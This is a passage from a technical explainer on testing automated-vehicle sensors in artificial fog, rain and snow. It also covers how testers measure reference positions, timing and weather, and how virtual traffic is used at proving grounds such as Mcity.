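with R in metres per second and D in metres. Suppose 20 mm/h of rain consists of 2 mm drops falling at their natural speed. Then β is about 0.0013 per metre, which corresponds to an MOR of 2.3 kilometres. If the same 20 mm/h consists of 0.6 mm drops drifting down at 1 metre per second, the MOR is about 108 metres. A gauge would give the same reading in both.

Some of the scattered light continues almost straight ahead and can still reach the target, so this formula overestimates the losses, but the contrast between the two rains remains. The radar echo of a small drop grows with up to the sixth power of its diameter, so a rain with the wrong drop sizes can be wrong by different amounts for lidar and radar.

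### How chambers and sprinklers make weather

Fog generators force water through fine nozzles at high pressure, which breaks it into droplets. The droplets gradually evaporate because the air in the chamber is not saturated. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes how operators in Clermont-Ferrand add water to hold the fog steady. They determine how much to add using a transmissometer, which measures how much light crosses a known length of air. They can also fill the chamber until visibility drops to 10 metres, then record sensor data as the droplets evaporate and visibility rises above 300 metres.

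Letting the fog clear gives a range of densities in one run. But small droplets evaporate faster than large ones, so fog that has thinned to an MOR of 80 metres may have a different mix of droplet sizes from fog held at 80 metres.

The fog is often uneven too. Where it touches a cold floor or wall, the air moves and the density fluctuates. Suppose a visibility meter reads an MOR of 50 metres, but the MOR is 100 metres along the farther half of a 40-metre path. The lidar would then receive about 2.7% of its clear-air echo, more than three times the 0.8% calculated from the meter reading.

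Rain systems usually spray water from nozzles in the ceiling. PAVIN's operators calculate the average intensity by dividing the flow of water by the floor area. In the original chamber, which was 30 metres long and 5.5 metres wide, 50 mm/h required about 138 litres a minute. This calculation cannot show where the water lands or what size the drops are, and several things can go wrong:

- Water collects in columns under the nozzles. In the JARI hall, lidars detected these columns as what *LIBRE* calls "rain pillars", which could look like objects to perception software.
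- Raising the water pressure to increase the intensity can also make the drops smaller, and switching to other nozzles can change them again.
- Drops may fall too slowly. A 2 mm drop released from rest needs about 5 metres to reach 95% of its natural speed, and a 5 mm drop needs about 10. PAVIN's nozzles were only about 2.1 metres above the floor. By the formula above, halving the speed of the drops doubles the amount of light they remove.
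- Walls stand much closer than they would on most roads. A vehicle in the middle of a 5.5-metre chamber has a wall less than 3 metres to each side, which can return lidar light and reflect radar waves towards other objects.

Outdoor tracks don't have the walls and low ceilings, but they are exposed to wind. *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) mapped the rain that sprinklers produced on CARISSMA's outdoor track at a nominal 10 mm/h. The intensity varied between 8 and 14 mm/h up to 80 metres from the sensors and fell below 2 mm/h beyond that. A dummy placed 100 metres away would therefore have had about 20 metres of nearly dry air in front of it.

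### Chambers and tracks compared

Régnier and colleagues, whose project ran from 2021 to 2024, found only seven facilities worldwide that could produce weather over a road scene and were open to outside users. The table lists all but one of them, a small US Army rain pad, and adds the Digitrans track in Austria. The last column gives the time a car takes to cross the weather zone at 50 km/h.

| Facility | Length of weather zone | Fog visibility | Rain | Crossing time |
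|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAVIN, France (original chamber) | 30 m | 10–1,000 m | 20–180 mm/h | 2.2 s |
| CARISSMA, Germany (indoor) | 50 m | 20–200 m | 16–98 mm/h | 3.6 s |
| DENSO, Japan (indoor) | 50 m | no fog | 4–50 mm/h | 3.6 s |
| JARI, Japan (indoor) | 100 m for rain, 200 m for fog | 10–80 m | 30, 50 or 80 mm/h | 7.2 s for rain |
| Digitrans, Austria (outdoor) | 100 m | not listed | 10–100 mm/h | 7.2 s |
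| KICT, South Korea (outdoor) | 400 m | down to 30 m | 50–100 mm/h | 29 s |
| Virginia Smart Road, US (outdoor) | 800 m | 3–90 m | 2–63 mm/h | 58 s |

Some of these facilities have changed since the inventory. Cerema, the French public agency that runs PAVIN, planned to replace the chamber with a 50-metre tunnel and announced that the new building, PAVIN Extreme Weather, would be inaugurated on 3 October 2024. CARISSMA's rain system now reaches 104 mm/h and includes drops up to 7 mm, according to *Rain system*, a page by THI, the university that operates it. JARI still advertised the same three rain levels in May 2026. Campbell Scientific, which supplied the Digitrans plant's weather station, reports that the plant opened in October 2022 and is 10 metres high. This height gives drops much more room to reach their natural speed.

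The main weakness of the indoor halls is that they are short. Under the 40-metre criterion used earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h must detect a pedestrian dummy from at least 40 metres away. If the dummy stands at the far end of 50 metres of rain, the car drives through only 10 metres of rain, for 0.7 seconds, before it must have detected the dummy, and its windscreen would still be almost dry. Wetting the car earlier would make the test closer to ordinary driving but would require a longer hall. At 130 km/h, the car would cross all 50 metres in 1.4 seconds.

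The long outdoor tracks allow such speeds, but less is known about their weather. Régnier and colleagues found no data on the uniformity, drop sizes or drop speeds of the rain on the Virginia Smart Road, where 75 towers carry the nozzles. The road can produce fog only when the air is cool and still. A developer may therefore have to choose between testing slowly in well-measured weather and testing fast in weather that must be measured again each day.

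### When heavier rain gave better lidar data

An experiment in the original PAVIN chamber showed that a nominal intensity can be misleading. For *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021) pointed five lidars at a pale panel, 1 metre square and 23 metres away. They ran the lidars one at a time to avoid interference, kept water off the sensors, and recorded for one minute in each condition. They used nine rain settings from 20 to 120 mm/h and eight fog settings with visibilities from 10 to 80 metres.

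The table gives the number of lidar points on the panel as a share of the number in clear air, for three of the rain settings.

| Lidar | 20 mm/h | 90 mm/h | 120 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-32 | 80% | below 20% | 100% |
| Ouster OS1-128 | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Livox Horizon | below 30% | almost 70% | about 30% |
| Cepton 860 | almost 100% | below 30% | 100% |
| AEye 4SightM | 100% | 80% | 100% |

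Three of the five lidars lost most of the panel at 90 mm/h and recovered it completely at 120 mm/h. The Ouster and the Livox also did worse at 20 mm/h than at 30. This happened because the operators used different rows of nozzles for different rain rates. They used the first row for 20 mm/h, the second for 30 to 80, the first and second together for 90, and the first and third for 120. The first row on its own produced many tiny droplets that hung in the air, much like fog.

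At 20 mm/h, a disdrometer, which measures the size and speed of drops, recorded drops concentrated around 0.6 mm across and a fall speed of 1 metre per second. Natural drops of that size fall at about 2.5 metres per second. For 23 metres of such rain, the earlier formula predicts an echo of roughly 30% to 50% of its clear-air strength, depending on how much scattered light still reaches the panel. The Velodyne, Ouster and Cepton recorded 40%, 10% and 30%, respectively. Droplets smaller than 0.2 mm, which the disdrometer could not detect, may explain the loss beyond the prediction.

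The drops resembled natural rain only at 30 and 120 mm/h, the only settings where the disdrometer readings matched the intensity that the operators had calculated from the water flow. Most of the lidars detected the panel well at both. A developer who tested only at 20 mm/h might have seen the lidar fail because of the fog-like droplets, while tests at only 30 and 120 mm/h would have suggested that rain has little effect at 23 metres, which may well be closer to the truth.

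The results in fog were more orderly. As the fog thinned, every lidar began to detect the panel again, the Livox and AEye at a visibility of 30 metres, the Ouster at 40, and the Velodyne and Cepton at 50. If the fog weakened infrared as much as visible light, the echoes at those visibilities were about 1% to 6% as strong as in clear air.

### Comparing artificial rain with natural rain

*Rain Validation* describes how the outdoor rain in REHEARSE was checked with a disdrometer, a small weather station, and containers that collected water for 30 minutes at each position. The containers were necessary because the disdrometer's intensity readings were unsuitable for artificial rain.

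One rotating sprinkler sprayed 6.88 litres a minute over a half-circle with a radius of 9 metres. That averages about 3 mm/h, so several sprinklers had to overlap to reach the planned intensities. With a fixed number of sprinklers, the track got shorter as the rain got heavier, from 112 metres at 10 mm/h to 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h.

For comparison, Raisuddin and colleagues left the instruments outdoors for five days, recorded 370 minutes of natural rain, and calculated how far the drop sizes in the artificial rain differed from the natural ones. They conclude that the artificial rain approximates both natural rain and the Marshall–Palmer distribution. This is useful evidence for the lighter settings, but the five days probably included little rain at 50 mm/h.

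ROADVIEW, the European project that produced REHEARSE, also measured how much water actually fell at each setting. Xia and colleagues give the averages:

| Facility | Intensity set (mm/h) | Intensity measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA outdoor track | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA outdoor track | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA outdoor track | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
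| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

In a test set to 50 mm/h, the actual rainfall would have been 31 mm/h at one site and 39 mm/h at the other. A developer who compared results from the two sites using only the settings could mistake the difference in rainfall for a difference between sensors.

Xia and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of natural and artificial rain so far. They collected more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain over a year in Zhengzhou, China, with intensities up to 20 mm/h. They then measured artificial rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area under three nozzles, at an unnamed single-lane facility set to "drizzle". At each point, a disdrometer counted the drops by size and speed, with 32 classes for each.

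The researchers treated each lengthwise row of points as a possible test path. They compared the drops on each path with those in natural rain of similar intensity and scored the match, with 1 being perfect. They also placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the number and brightness of the lidar points on it with those in recordings of the same type of lidar and dummy in natural rain. Path VI is an extra path between IV and V, and they estimated its rain by interpolation.

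| Path | Mean intensity (mm/h) | Match with natural drops | Lidar points on the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 0.49 | too many |
| II | 15.8 | 0.23 | near or below the natural range |
| III | 15.2 | 0.25 | near or below the natural range |
| IV | 11.3 | 0.43 | close to the natural range |
| V | 6.4 | 0.69 | well above the natural range |
| VI | 8.9 | 0.46 | close to the natural range |

Paths II and V are about 1.8 metres apart, roughly the width of a car, so the left side of a vehicle could get two and a half times as much rain as the right. The drops on the wettest paths were the least like natural rain, with too many small, slow ones. The operator had selected drizzle, but every path had moderate or heavy rain on BSI's scale.

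Path V had the most natural drops but not the most natural lidar data, so realistic drops do not guarantee realistic lidar data. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, which they describe as equivalent to natural rain of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h. These margins give the uncertainty in each equivalent value, not the variation in rain along the path. On path IV, the rain varies from point to point with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. The ranking also depends on weights that the researchers chose, and it covers only one setting at one facility.

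Natural reference data are scarcest for heavy rain. The Zhengzhou samples stop at 20 mm/h, while JARI's lightest setting is 30 mm/h and CARISSMA's indoor range starts at 16 mm/h. Most artificial test rain is therefore heavier than the natural rain in the best available comparison. Standards are of little help yet, because an ISO working group is still preparing methods for testing perception sensors in adverse weather, based on a draft standard for lidar.

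### Camera detectors in measured fog and rain

Researchers can also measure how much artificial weather degrades the output of recognition software. For *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) recorded a car, a ball and a pedestrian dummy in CARISSMA's hall with stereo cameras and lidars. They moved the targets from 5 to 50 metres away in 5-metre steps. At each distance they recorded five rain intensities from 20 to 100 mm/h, and about ten minutes of fog as visibility rose from 8 to 100 metres. Because the visibility readings fluctuated, they recommend averaging them over at least 30 seconds.

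They then ran two widely used detectors, YOLO11x and DETR, on a sample of the camera images. Each detector gives every object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the researchers ignored detections below 0.5. In dry conditions, both detectors found the dummy at 50 metres. At 40 metres in 80 mm/h of rain, YOLO11x detected it with a score of 0.51 and DETR with 0.87. At the same distance in 100 mm/h of rain, YOLO11x missed it, while DETR still detected it with a score of 0.87.

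In fog with a visibility (meteorological optical range) of about 10 metres, both detectors recognised the dummy from 10 metres away, with scores of 0.83 and 0.98. By definition, only about 5% of the dummy's contrast should have remained at that distance. The detectors may cope well with low contrast, or the fog between the camera and the dummy may have been thinner than at the visibility meter.

A confidence score is the software's own estimate, so a high score does not show that a detection is correct. A companion paper, *Sensor Calibration and Data Analysis of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Behret, Kushtanova and colleagues, 2025), uses measures that need no detector, such as the number of lidar points that fit the surface of the ball. Neither set of results includes a comparison with natural weather, and Fadl and colleagues note that the hall lacks the wind and dust of real roads.

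### Rain at driving speed, spray and dirt

In windless rain, an upright, forward-facing sensor cover would receive almost no water while the vehicle is stationary, but much more when it is moving. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), 2 mm drops falling at 6.5 metres per second appear to come from about 65° off the vertical. The cover would then receive 13.9/6.5, or about 2.1, times as much water as the same area of ground. In 20 mm/h of rain, that is about 43 litres per square metre per hour.

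A climatic wind tunnel can reproduce driving through rain while the car stays in place, because a fan blows air and drops towards it. Xia and colleagues cite work by Pao and colleagues on wind-driven rain and drops that cling to sensors, among studies that found less sharp images and altered edges and contrast. To imitate a given rain, the operator has to match the drops that a moving sensor would meet, not the depth of water on the tunnel floor. A tunnel suits studies of wet sensor covers, but it is usually too short to place a pedestrian at a realistic detection distance.

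Producing spray requires real tyres on a wet road. Raisuddin and colleagues describe a lidar dataset, SemanticSpray, in which vehicles raised spray after the rain had stopped. Fadl and colleagues found that reflections from the wet floor could lower the detectors' confidence in recognising a car. Given these findings, it seems too strong to claim that tracks that only wet the road surface affect grip but not perception, which is why Régnier and colleagues left them out of their inventory.

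Indoor halls are generally too short for spray at motorway speeds. At 100 km/h, a car two seconds behind another is 56 metres back, so the leading car would leave a 50-metre wet zone before the follower entered it. A longer stretch of wet road, even without falling rain, would be a better test of spray. Digitrans built its plant outdoors partly to combine rain with spray from vehicles, its research director told Automotive Testing Technology International.

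Dirt, salt and ice also build up on sensors, and wipers or washers remove them unevenly. Montalban and colleagues kept drops off the sensors, which made their measurements of the air easier to interpret but left out a problem that every vehicle has in rain. A tester can separate the effect of a wet sensor cover from that of rain in the air by recording the same target with a clean cover in dry air, a wet cover in dry air, and a wet cover in rain. US DOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) found that, in closed-track tests of five vehicles, rain and ice impaired even systems with both radar and cameras, though less consistently than they impaired a system with cameras alone.

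### Snow and the wait for natural weather

Snow is the hardest of the three to produce. Of the facilities Régnier and colleagues reviewed, only the Korean and Virginia tracks could make it, and only in very cold weather. The Korean track can produce up to 5 cm an hour. Snow-making nozzles generally spray water that freezes into small, rounded grains, whereas natural flakes are branched and often much larger. Flakes fall at about 1 metre per second, so they stay in a lidar's view several times longer than raindrops. Wind can also lift them again after they land.

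Developers therefore often travel to places with natural snow. ROADVIEW used artificial rain and fog for REHEARSE, but a presentation by ROADVIEW (2025) shows winter tests in Lapland and evaluation drives on public roads around Tampere in Finland. A northern proving ground has reliable snow cover for months, but testers there cannot choose the density of a snowfall or reproduce an earlier one.

Natural rain is also hard to schedule, as the records from Zhengzhou and Ingolstadt show. More than 10,000 rainy minutes in a year is only about 2% of the time, and the REHEARSE team detected rain in about 5% of the minutes it recorded. A developer who also needs darkness, a minimum intensity and a closed road would have far fewer usable minutes.

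A developer can use recordings of natural rain to calibrate a chamber instead of running every test outdoors. Whenever it rains, a parked vehicle can record a dummy at fixed distances while a disdrometer nearby measures the drops. Xia and colleagues used natural-rain recordings made this way. The developer can then place the same sensors and dummy in a chamber and adjust the nozzles until both the drops and the sensor data resemble the natural recordings. The chamber can repeat that condition as often as necessary, although settings heavier than any recorded rain would remain unchecked against natural data.

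## Measuring what was really present during a test

Suppose a perception system tested in artificial rain first reports a dummy at 32 metres, when the criterion is 40. The system may be poor at detecting people in rain, but the rain may also have been twice as heavy as planned, or a clock error may have shifted the measured distance. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs a record of where every object was and another of the weather, light and road surface. Both records must be independent of the system under test, because a fault in its sensors could otherwise affect both the test result and the records used to check it.

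### Satellite receivers and inertial units

An ordinary satellite receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites, and is typically off by a few metres. Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning reduces the error to a few centimetres. A nearby base station at a surveyed point receives the same signals and sends correction data to the vehicle. The vehicle's receiver also tracks the phase of the satellites' radio waves, which are about 19 cm long. This gives much finer measurements than timing alone.

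An inertial unit, which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, tracks movement between satellite readings. It needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a half-metre position error after 10 seconds. *Odyssey* (2025), a driving dataset that includes tunnels and parking garages, reports that even small buildings and short underpasses can make RTK less accurate, and that brief signal losses can cause significant drift. Satellite references are therefore least reliable in town replicas and covered weather halls. Indoors, a tester may have to place targets on surveyed marks instead.

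In *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors*, Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026) fitted such units to a sensor car and seven target vehicles. The manufacturer states an accuracy of 1 cm in position and 0.03° in angle under ideal conditions. The measured distance between two vehicles includes both units' errors, so it could be off by about 2 cm.

Heading errors matter more at long range. If the sensor car's heading is off by 0.03°, a target 100 metres away appears 5 cm too far to one side. Euro NCAP requires laboratories to measure position to 3 cm and the test vehicle's heading to 0.1°. At 100 metres, a heading error of 0.1° shifts the target by 17 cm.

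A receiver locates one point on a vehicle, but the sensors detect its surfaces. Berthold and colleagues therefore made a 3D scan of every vehicle to work out which part had returned an echo. One delivery van had a plastic cargo box that let some radar waves through. Reflections inside the box could produce detections far behind the van, which a tester without the scan might mistake for another object.

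The instruments can also change how a target appears. Three ordinary cars in the dataset carried aluminium roof racks for the antennas and other equipment. The scans include the racks, so they match the sensor data, but the cars no longer look exactly like those on public roads. A pedestrian can carry the equipment in a backpack, but Hoss and colleagues point out that this alters the person's appearance too.

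### Driving robots

Driving robots turn the steering wheel and press the pedals to make a vehicle follow a planned path. According to Regnier and colleagues, test protocols allow deviations of no more than about 10 cm or 0.1 km/h, a precision that a human driver cannot achieve. Even a constant speed error of 0.1 km/h puts the vehicle 11 cm from its planned position after four seconds.

Testers still need to measure the path the vehicle actually took, especially when an automated vehicle steers itself, because there is no robot to keep its path the same from run to run.

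### Timing errors and the accuracy of the reference

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 13.9 metres per second. If the clocks of the perception system and the reference differ by 10 milliseconds, the vehicle's positions in the two records differ by about 14 cm. At 130 km/h, the difference is 36 cm.

A timing error can look like a fault in perception. Suppose a car approaches a stationary dummy at 50 km/h, and the recording computer stamps each detection 10 milliseconds late. By the stamped time, the car is 14 cm closer to the dummy, so the system appears to overestimate the distance by 14 cm. At 25 km/h, the apparent error would halve. If the car reversed away from the dummy, the system would appear to underestimate the distance. A constant error in the distance measurement would not change with speed or direction, so runs at different speeds and in both directions can help identify the cause.

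Delays in the perception software are real faults. If the software takes 100 milliseconds to process an image and does not allow for the car's movement in that time, the positions in its object list are off by 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. A tester who shifted the two records in time until they matched would remove the clock error but also hide this delay.

Using one time source for both records is safer. Euro NCAP requires laboratories to synchronise the vehicle and target data using satellite time, and to record at least 100 readings per second. At 100 readings per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 14 cm between readings, so the tester has to interpolate the reference data to the time of each sensor measurement.

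A reference must be much more accurate than the system under test to measure the system's error well. If the random errors of the system and the reference are independent, the measured error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a system with a typical error of 20 cm, the measured error would be 20.6 cm if the reference had an error of 5 cm, and 28 cm if it had an error of 20 cm.

A constant clock error does not average out over many runs. Whether it matters depends on the metric. A position error of 14 cm hardly affects a detection distance of 40 metres, but it could determine whether a pedestrian at the edge of the car's path counts as inside it.

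### The IGN camera tracking system

An automated vehicle may navigate by satellite, so a reference system that also uses satellites could share some of its errors. For the PRISSMA project, the French mapping agency IGN built a system that tracks the vehicle with roadside cameras instead. Regnier and colleagues describe it as suited to small areas, such as a roundabout, and speeds of 15 to 50 km/h. IGN aimed for ten positions per second, accurate to 2 cm in each direction.

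The full system has four poles, each with three cameras. It works as follows:

1. Surveyors measure the positions of the cameras and of fixed points in the scene, such as the corners of letters painted on the road. They also measure the spacing of 15 coded markers attached to the vehicle.
2. The cameras photograph the moving vehicle simultaneously.
3. Software finds the markers in each image and calculates the direction from the camera to each marker.
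4. A program combines the directions from all the cameras with the known marker spacing to calculate the vehicle's position and heading.

IGN wanted all the cameras to take their images within 1 millisecond of each other, during which a vehicle at 36 km/h travels 1 cm. An inexpensive satellite receiver triggers the cameras on each pole. In the laboratory, the signals from the four receivers differed by at most about 78 nanoseconds. The cameras' response times varied by less than 50 microseconds, during which a vehicle at 36 km/h travels 0.5 mm. Exposures also have to be short, because a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 2 cm in 1.44 milliseconds.

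The first full-scale test, in November 2023, used one pole and three cameras at a site near Paris owned by the car-parts supplier Valeo. Recording began at dusk, so the team had to brighten the images before the software could find the markers. The software then found about 80% of the markers it should have been able to detect. Two cameras turned slightly during the recording, probably because their cables pulled on them, and the team corrected for this by tracking fixed points.

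One camera was also out of sync by one image, or 100 milliseconds. The team evaluated a two-second stretch at 14 km/h, where this offset amounts to 39 cm but is hard to notice in the images. A strip of tape on each wheel can reveal the problem, because synchronised cameras should show the tape at the same angle. The team estimated an uncertainty of about 6 mm in each direction for this stretch.

The second test, in January 2024, used all four poles at a 25-metre roundabout on a track run by the test company UTAC. A connection fault disabled two of the 12 cameras, and an incorrect setting halved the planned rate to five images per second. The three cameras in one corner recorded six per second, so most of their images did not coincide with those from the other cameras.

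The team calculated the main path from the remaining seven cameras. The estimated error averaged 5.8 mm in each horizontal direction, and the estimated heading error was 0.04°. About 80% of the positions had an uncertainty below 1 cm. The few above 2 cm were on the roads into and out of the roundabout, where the cameras had poor viewing angles.

As a check, the team calculated a separate path from the images of the three cameras that were out of sync. It differed from the main path by a median of 9 mm, which is good evidence that the image processing was accurate. However, both paths relied on the same surveyed points, so an error in the survey could affect both.

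The accuracy applies to the moments when the cameras took images. At five images per second, linear interpolation between positions could add 10 cm of error, so the team recommends a more elaborate method. The highest speed in the evaluated runs was about 36 km/h. Surveying the site took four people five hours. The system cannot work in fog, and IGN has not tested it in rain or snow. The markers measure up to 40 by 60 cm, so they are better suited to the vehicle under test than to a target whose appearance matters.

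### Instruments for weather, light and the road surface

Testers can measure the meteorological optical range (MOR) of fog with a scatter meter, as well as with the transmissometers used in fog chambers. The scatter meter's receiver sits at an angle to the light source and measures how much light the droplets deflect towards it. The meter samples a small volume of air, so it can miss denser fog a few metres away.

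A transmissometer's accuracy depends on its length. Over 10 metres, fog with an MOR of 50 metres lets through about 55% of the light. If the instrument reads 54%, the calculated MOR changes by only about 1.5 metres. At an MOR of 1,000 metres, about 97% gets through, and a reading of 96% would give an MOR of about 740 metres. A short transmissometer therefore suits dense fog much better than thin fog.

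Regnier and colleagues consider MOR enough to describe natural fog in a test, but recommend also measuring droplet size in artificial fog. Testers using lidar have reason to measure droplet size in both, because it affects how much infrared light gets through.

A bucket gauge measures the volume of rain accurately but slowly. A common design tips after every 0.2 mm of rain, which takes 72 seconds at 10 mm/h, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel a kilometre. Disdrometers and sensors that register the impact of drops respond within seconds, but they calculate the intensity indirectly, so Regnier and colleagues rate them as less accurate.

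The instruments can disagree most in artificial rain, as the lidar experiment at Clermont-Ferrand showed. One reason is that a disdrometer can miss very small droplets that still add water to a container. Errors in drop size also matter because volume depends on the cube of the diameter, so overestimating every diameter by 10% makes the calculated volume 33% too high.

Containers and disdrometers can also measure for different lengths of time. According to *Rain Validation*, the REHEARSE team ran its disdrometer for one minute at each position but left the containers out for much longer. If a rotating sprinkler wets the disdrometer only in bursts, a one-minute sample may differ from the average over a longer period. The tester can use containers to measure the amount of water before a series of runs, and a disdrometer to measure drop sizes and detect changes during each run.

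Snowfall intensity is measured as the depth of water after melting, so gauges need heating. Road-surface sensors can detect whether the road is dry or wet, and some measure the depth of the water. Their readings matter even in clear weather, because a road can stay wet long after rain stops.

Lux meters respond almost immediately, but testers have to read them often enough to catch changes in the light. Euro NCAP asks laboratories to record light, wind, air temperature and track temperature at least every 30 minutes, and preferably before every test. A 30-minute interval is enough in steady daylight. On a clear evening at middle latitudes, however, the light can fall from about 400 lux at sunset to about 3 lux half an hour later, so tests at dusk need a reading for every run.

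### The record for each run

Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Assessment Criteria Calculation* (2026) specifies a common file format for its tests. Each run has a time stamp, the vehicle's software version, any robustness layer, and a note of whether the laboratory completed or aborted it. The data include the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle and the target, along with video.

This is enough to reconstruct the movements, but the specified data channels do not include weather or light readings. Laboratories have to keep those separately. For later comparison with an ODD, it would be better to store them with the run:

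| Condition | Readings to store | When to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | MOR at several points, and droplet sizes | throughout the run |
| Rain | intensity, drop sizes and speeds, nozzle settings, and the latest container measurements | throughout the run |
| Snow | intensity as melted water, and flake sizes | throughout the run |
| Light | lux along the path and at the target, direction of the sun, and lamps in use | before and after the run, or continuously at dusk |
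| Road surface | dry, wet or snow-covered, water depth, and temperature | before each run |
| Air | temperature, wind speed and wind direction | throughout the run |
| Sensor covers | photographs showing water, ice or dirt | before and after the run |

The record should also contain the instruments' positions, averaging times and estimated errors. Storing the original readings is better than storing only a label such as "heavy rain". If the developer later raises the ODD's rain limit from 7.6 to 10 mm/h, they can use the readings to find which earlier runs fall within the new limit.

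The raw sensor signals and the object list belong in the same record, with timestamps from the same clock. The tester can then check the rain intensity at the moment of a missed detection, as well as the average for the whole run.

### Public roads

On public roads, most other road users carry no instruments. People can label the vehicle's own recordings, but they may miss whatever its sensors missed. Hoss and colleagues describe several other sources of reference data, including roadside sensors, which can cover a junction or a stretch of motorway, and drones, which can see past vehicles that block the view from the ground. Drone video also makes errors easier for people to spot, although trees and bridges can hide road users from above. Dense fog could block the view of both the drone's camera and the vehicle's.

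Another proposal is to use the majority result from the vehicle's own sensors as the reference. If the radar and lidar detect a pedestrian but the camera does not, the tester counts this as a miss by the camera. The method would be cheap enough for very long drives, but Hoss and colleagues found no published demonstration on real vehicle data. It could also fail in bad weather. If fog hid the pedestrian from both the camera and lidar, the majority result would be wrong, and the tester would count the radar's correct detection as false.

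Labels can also be wrong when every object is visible. A rotating lidar commonly takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 3 metres. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined ten sequences from each of three driving datasets and found labels for moving objects up to 2.5 metres out of place. Annotators had probably fitted boxes to lidar points from one moment but given the boxes the timestamp of another. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and tended to grow with speed. With the 2-metre matching limit used by nuScenes, an error of 2.5 metres could cause a correct detection to be scored as both a miss and a false detection.

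To see how much this affects test scores, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors of similar size to the labels of one dataset, Argoverse 2. The VoxelNeXt detector's average precision, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. The detector's output was the same in both cases, so the label errors caused the whole drop. That drop of 4.5 points is larger than VoxelNeXt's original lead of 2.3 points over an earlier detector.

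The size of the errors in the original labels is less certain. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the ones with the fastest traffic. The other vehicles carried no instruments, so the estimates depend on the researchers' correction method. A developer could check labels more directly by driving a car with an RTK receiver through the traffic being recorded and comparing the labels for that car with its measured path. Any timing errors found this way probably affect the labels for other vehicles too.

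Weather is also harder to measure on public roads. At 130 km/h, a vehicle travels more than 2 km in a minute, so a roadside weather station describes only a small part of its route. Instruments on the vehicle can take readings along the whole route, but the vehicle's movement changes the speed and angle at which raindrops reach them. A developer can drive repeatedly past a fixed station in steady rain, compare the vehicle's readings with the station's, and use the results to correct the vehicle's readings elsewhere.

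## Adding virtual objects and testing on the intended roads

A proving ground can provide roads, a few moving targets and sometimes artificial rain, but not a junction full of traffic. Developers can supply what is missing by adding virtual road users while a real car drives on the track, or by driving the car on the roads where it will work. Virtual road users are safe and repeatable, but they reflect no light or radio waves. On public roads everything is real, but the tester cannot choose what happens.

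### Where virtual objects enter the system

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle responds to a partly or wholly virtual world. Testers can insert a virtual object at several points between the scene and the planning software. The test provides no evidence about how the parts of the system before the insertion point would handle a real object.

| The virtual object enters as | What has to handle it | What the test leaves out |
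|---|---|---|
| a radio message from the roadside | communication and planning software | all sensors and recognition software |
| an entry in the object list | planning software | all sensors and recognition software |
| pixels or lidar points added to the sensor data | recognition and planning software | the sensor's response to a physical object |
| a picture on a screen in front of the camera | the camera and the software behind it | real brightness and depth, and the other sensors |

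*Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) used the screen method with a real automated vehicle on a test bench. A person on a second bench cycled through the same virtual street, so the car and the cyclist could react to each other safely. The screen showed 60 images per second, so at 50 km/h the scene would jump 23 cm between images. An ordinary screen also cannot match the brightness of headlights or the sun. A system that measures distance by comparing images from two cameras would measure the distance to the screen instead of the distance to the virtual cyclist.

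### Virtual traffic at Mcity and ZalaZONE

Mcity is the University of Michigan's closed test site in Ann Arbor, with traffic lights, roundabouts and a short main road. Régnier and colleagues describe an early method in which the site's roadside equipment sent real cars data about virtual ones by radio. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) used such a link with an Audi A3. This method suits vehicles that share their positions by radio, but it doesn't use cameras, radar or lidar.

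More recently, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, surrounded a real Lincoln MKZ with virtual traffic. The car ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The test worked as a loop:

1. Mcity's computers placed a virtual copy of the car in a simulation of the site, synchronised with the real car and the real traffic lights.
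2. Simulated drivers reacted to the copy.
3. The computers sent the positions of the virtual vehicles to the driving software.
4. The software planned a path, the real car followed it, and its new position went back into the simulation.

To simplify the test, the researchers bypassed the perception software and gave the planning software the true position of every object. In one run, the Lincoln entered a junction on a green light while a virtual vehicle ran a red light from the side. The Lincoln slowed down but still hit the virtual vehicle. Perception could not have caused this crash because the planning software already had the other vehicle's exact position.

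The same applies to the paper's simulated results. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and hit the pedestrian in 79% of the tests where one crossed away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues call that test "detect and respond", but it covered only the response because they bypassed perception. Using its own sensors, Autoware could also have missed pedestrians or detected them late.

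For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with physical targets on the same site. A dummy car turned across the Tesla's path in five runs, and a child dummy crossed the road in five more. The Tesla approached at about 20 mph (32 km/h) and avoided the target all ten times. It relied on its own sensors, so these runs did involve perception, but the testers could not tell how far away it had detected the targets because they had no access to its object list.

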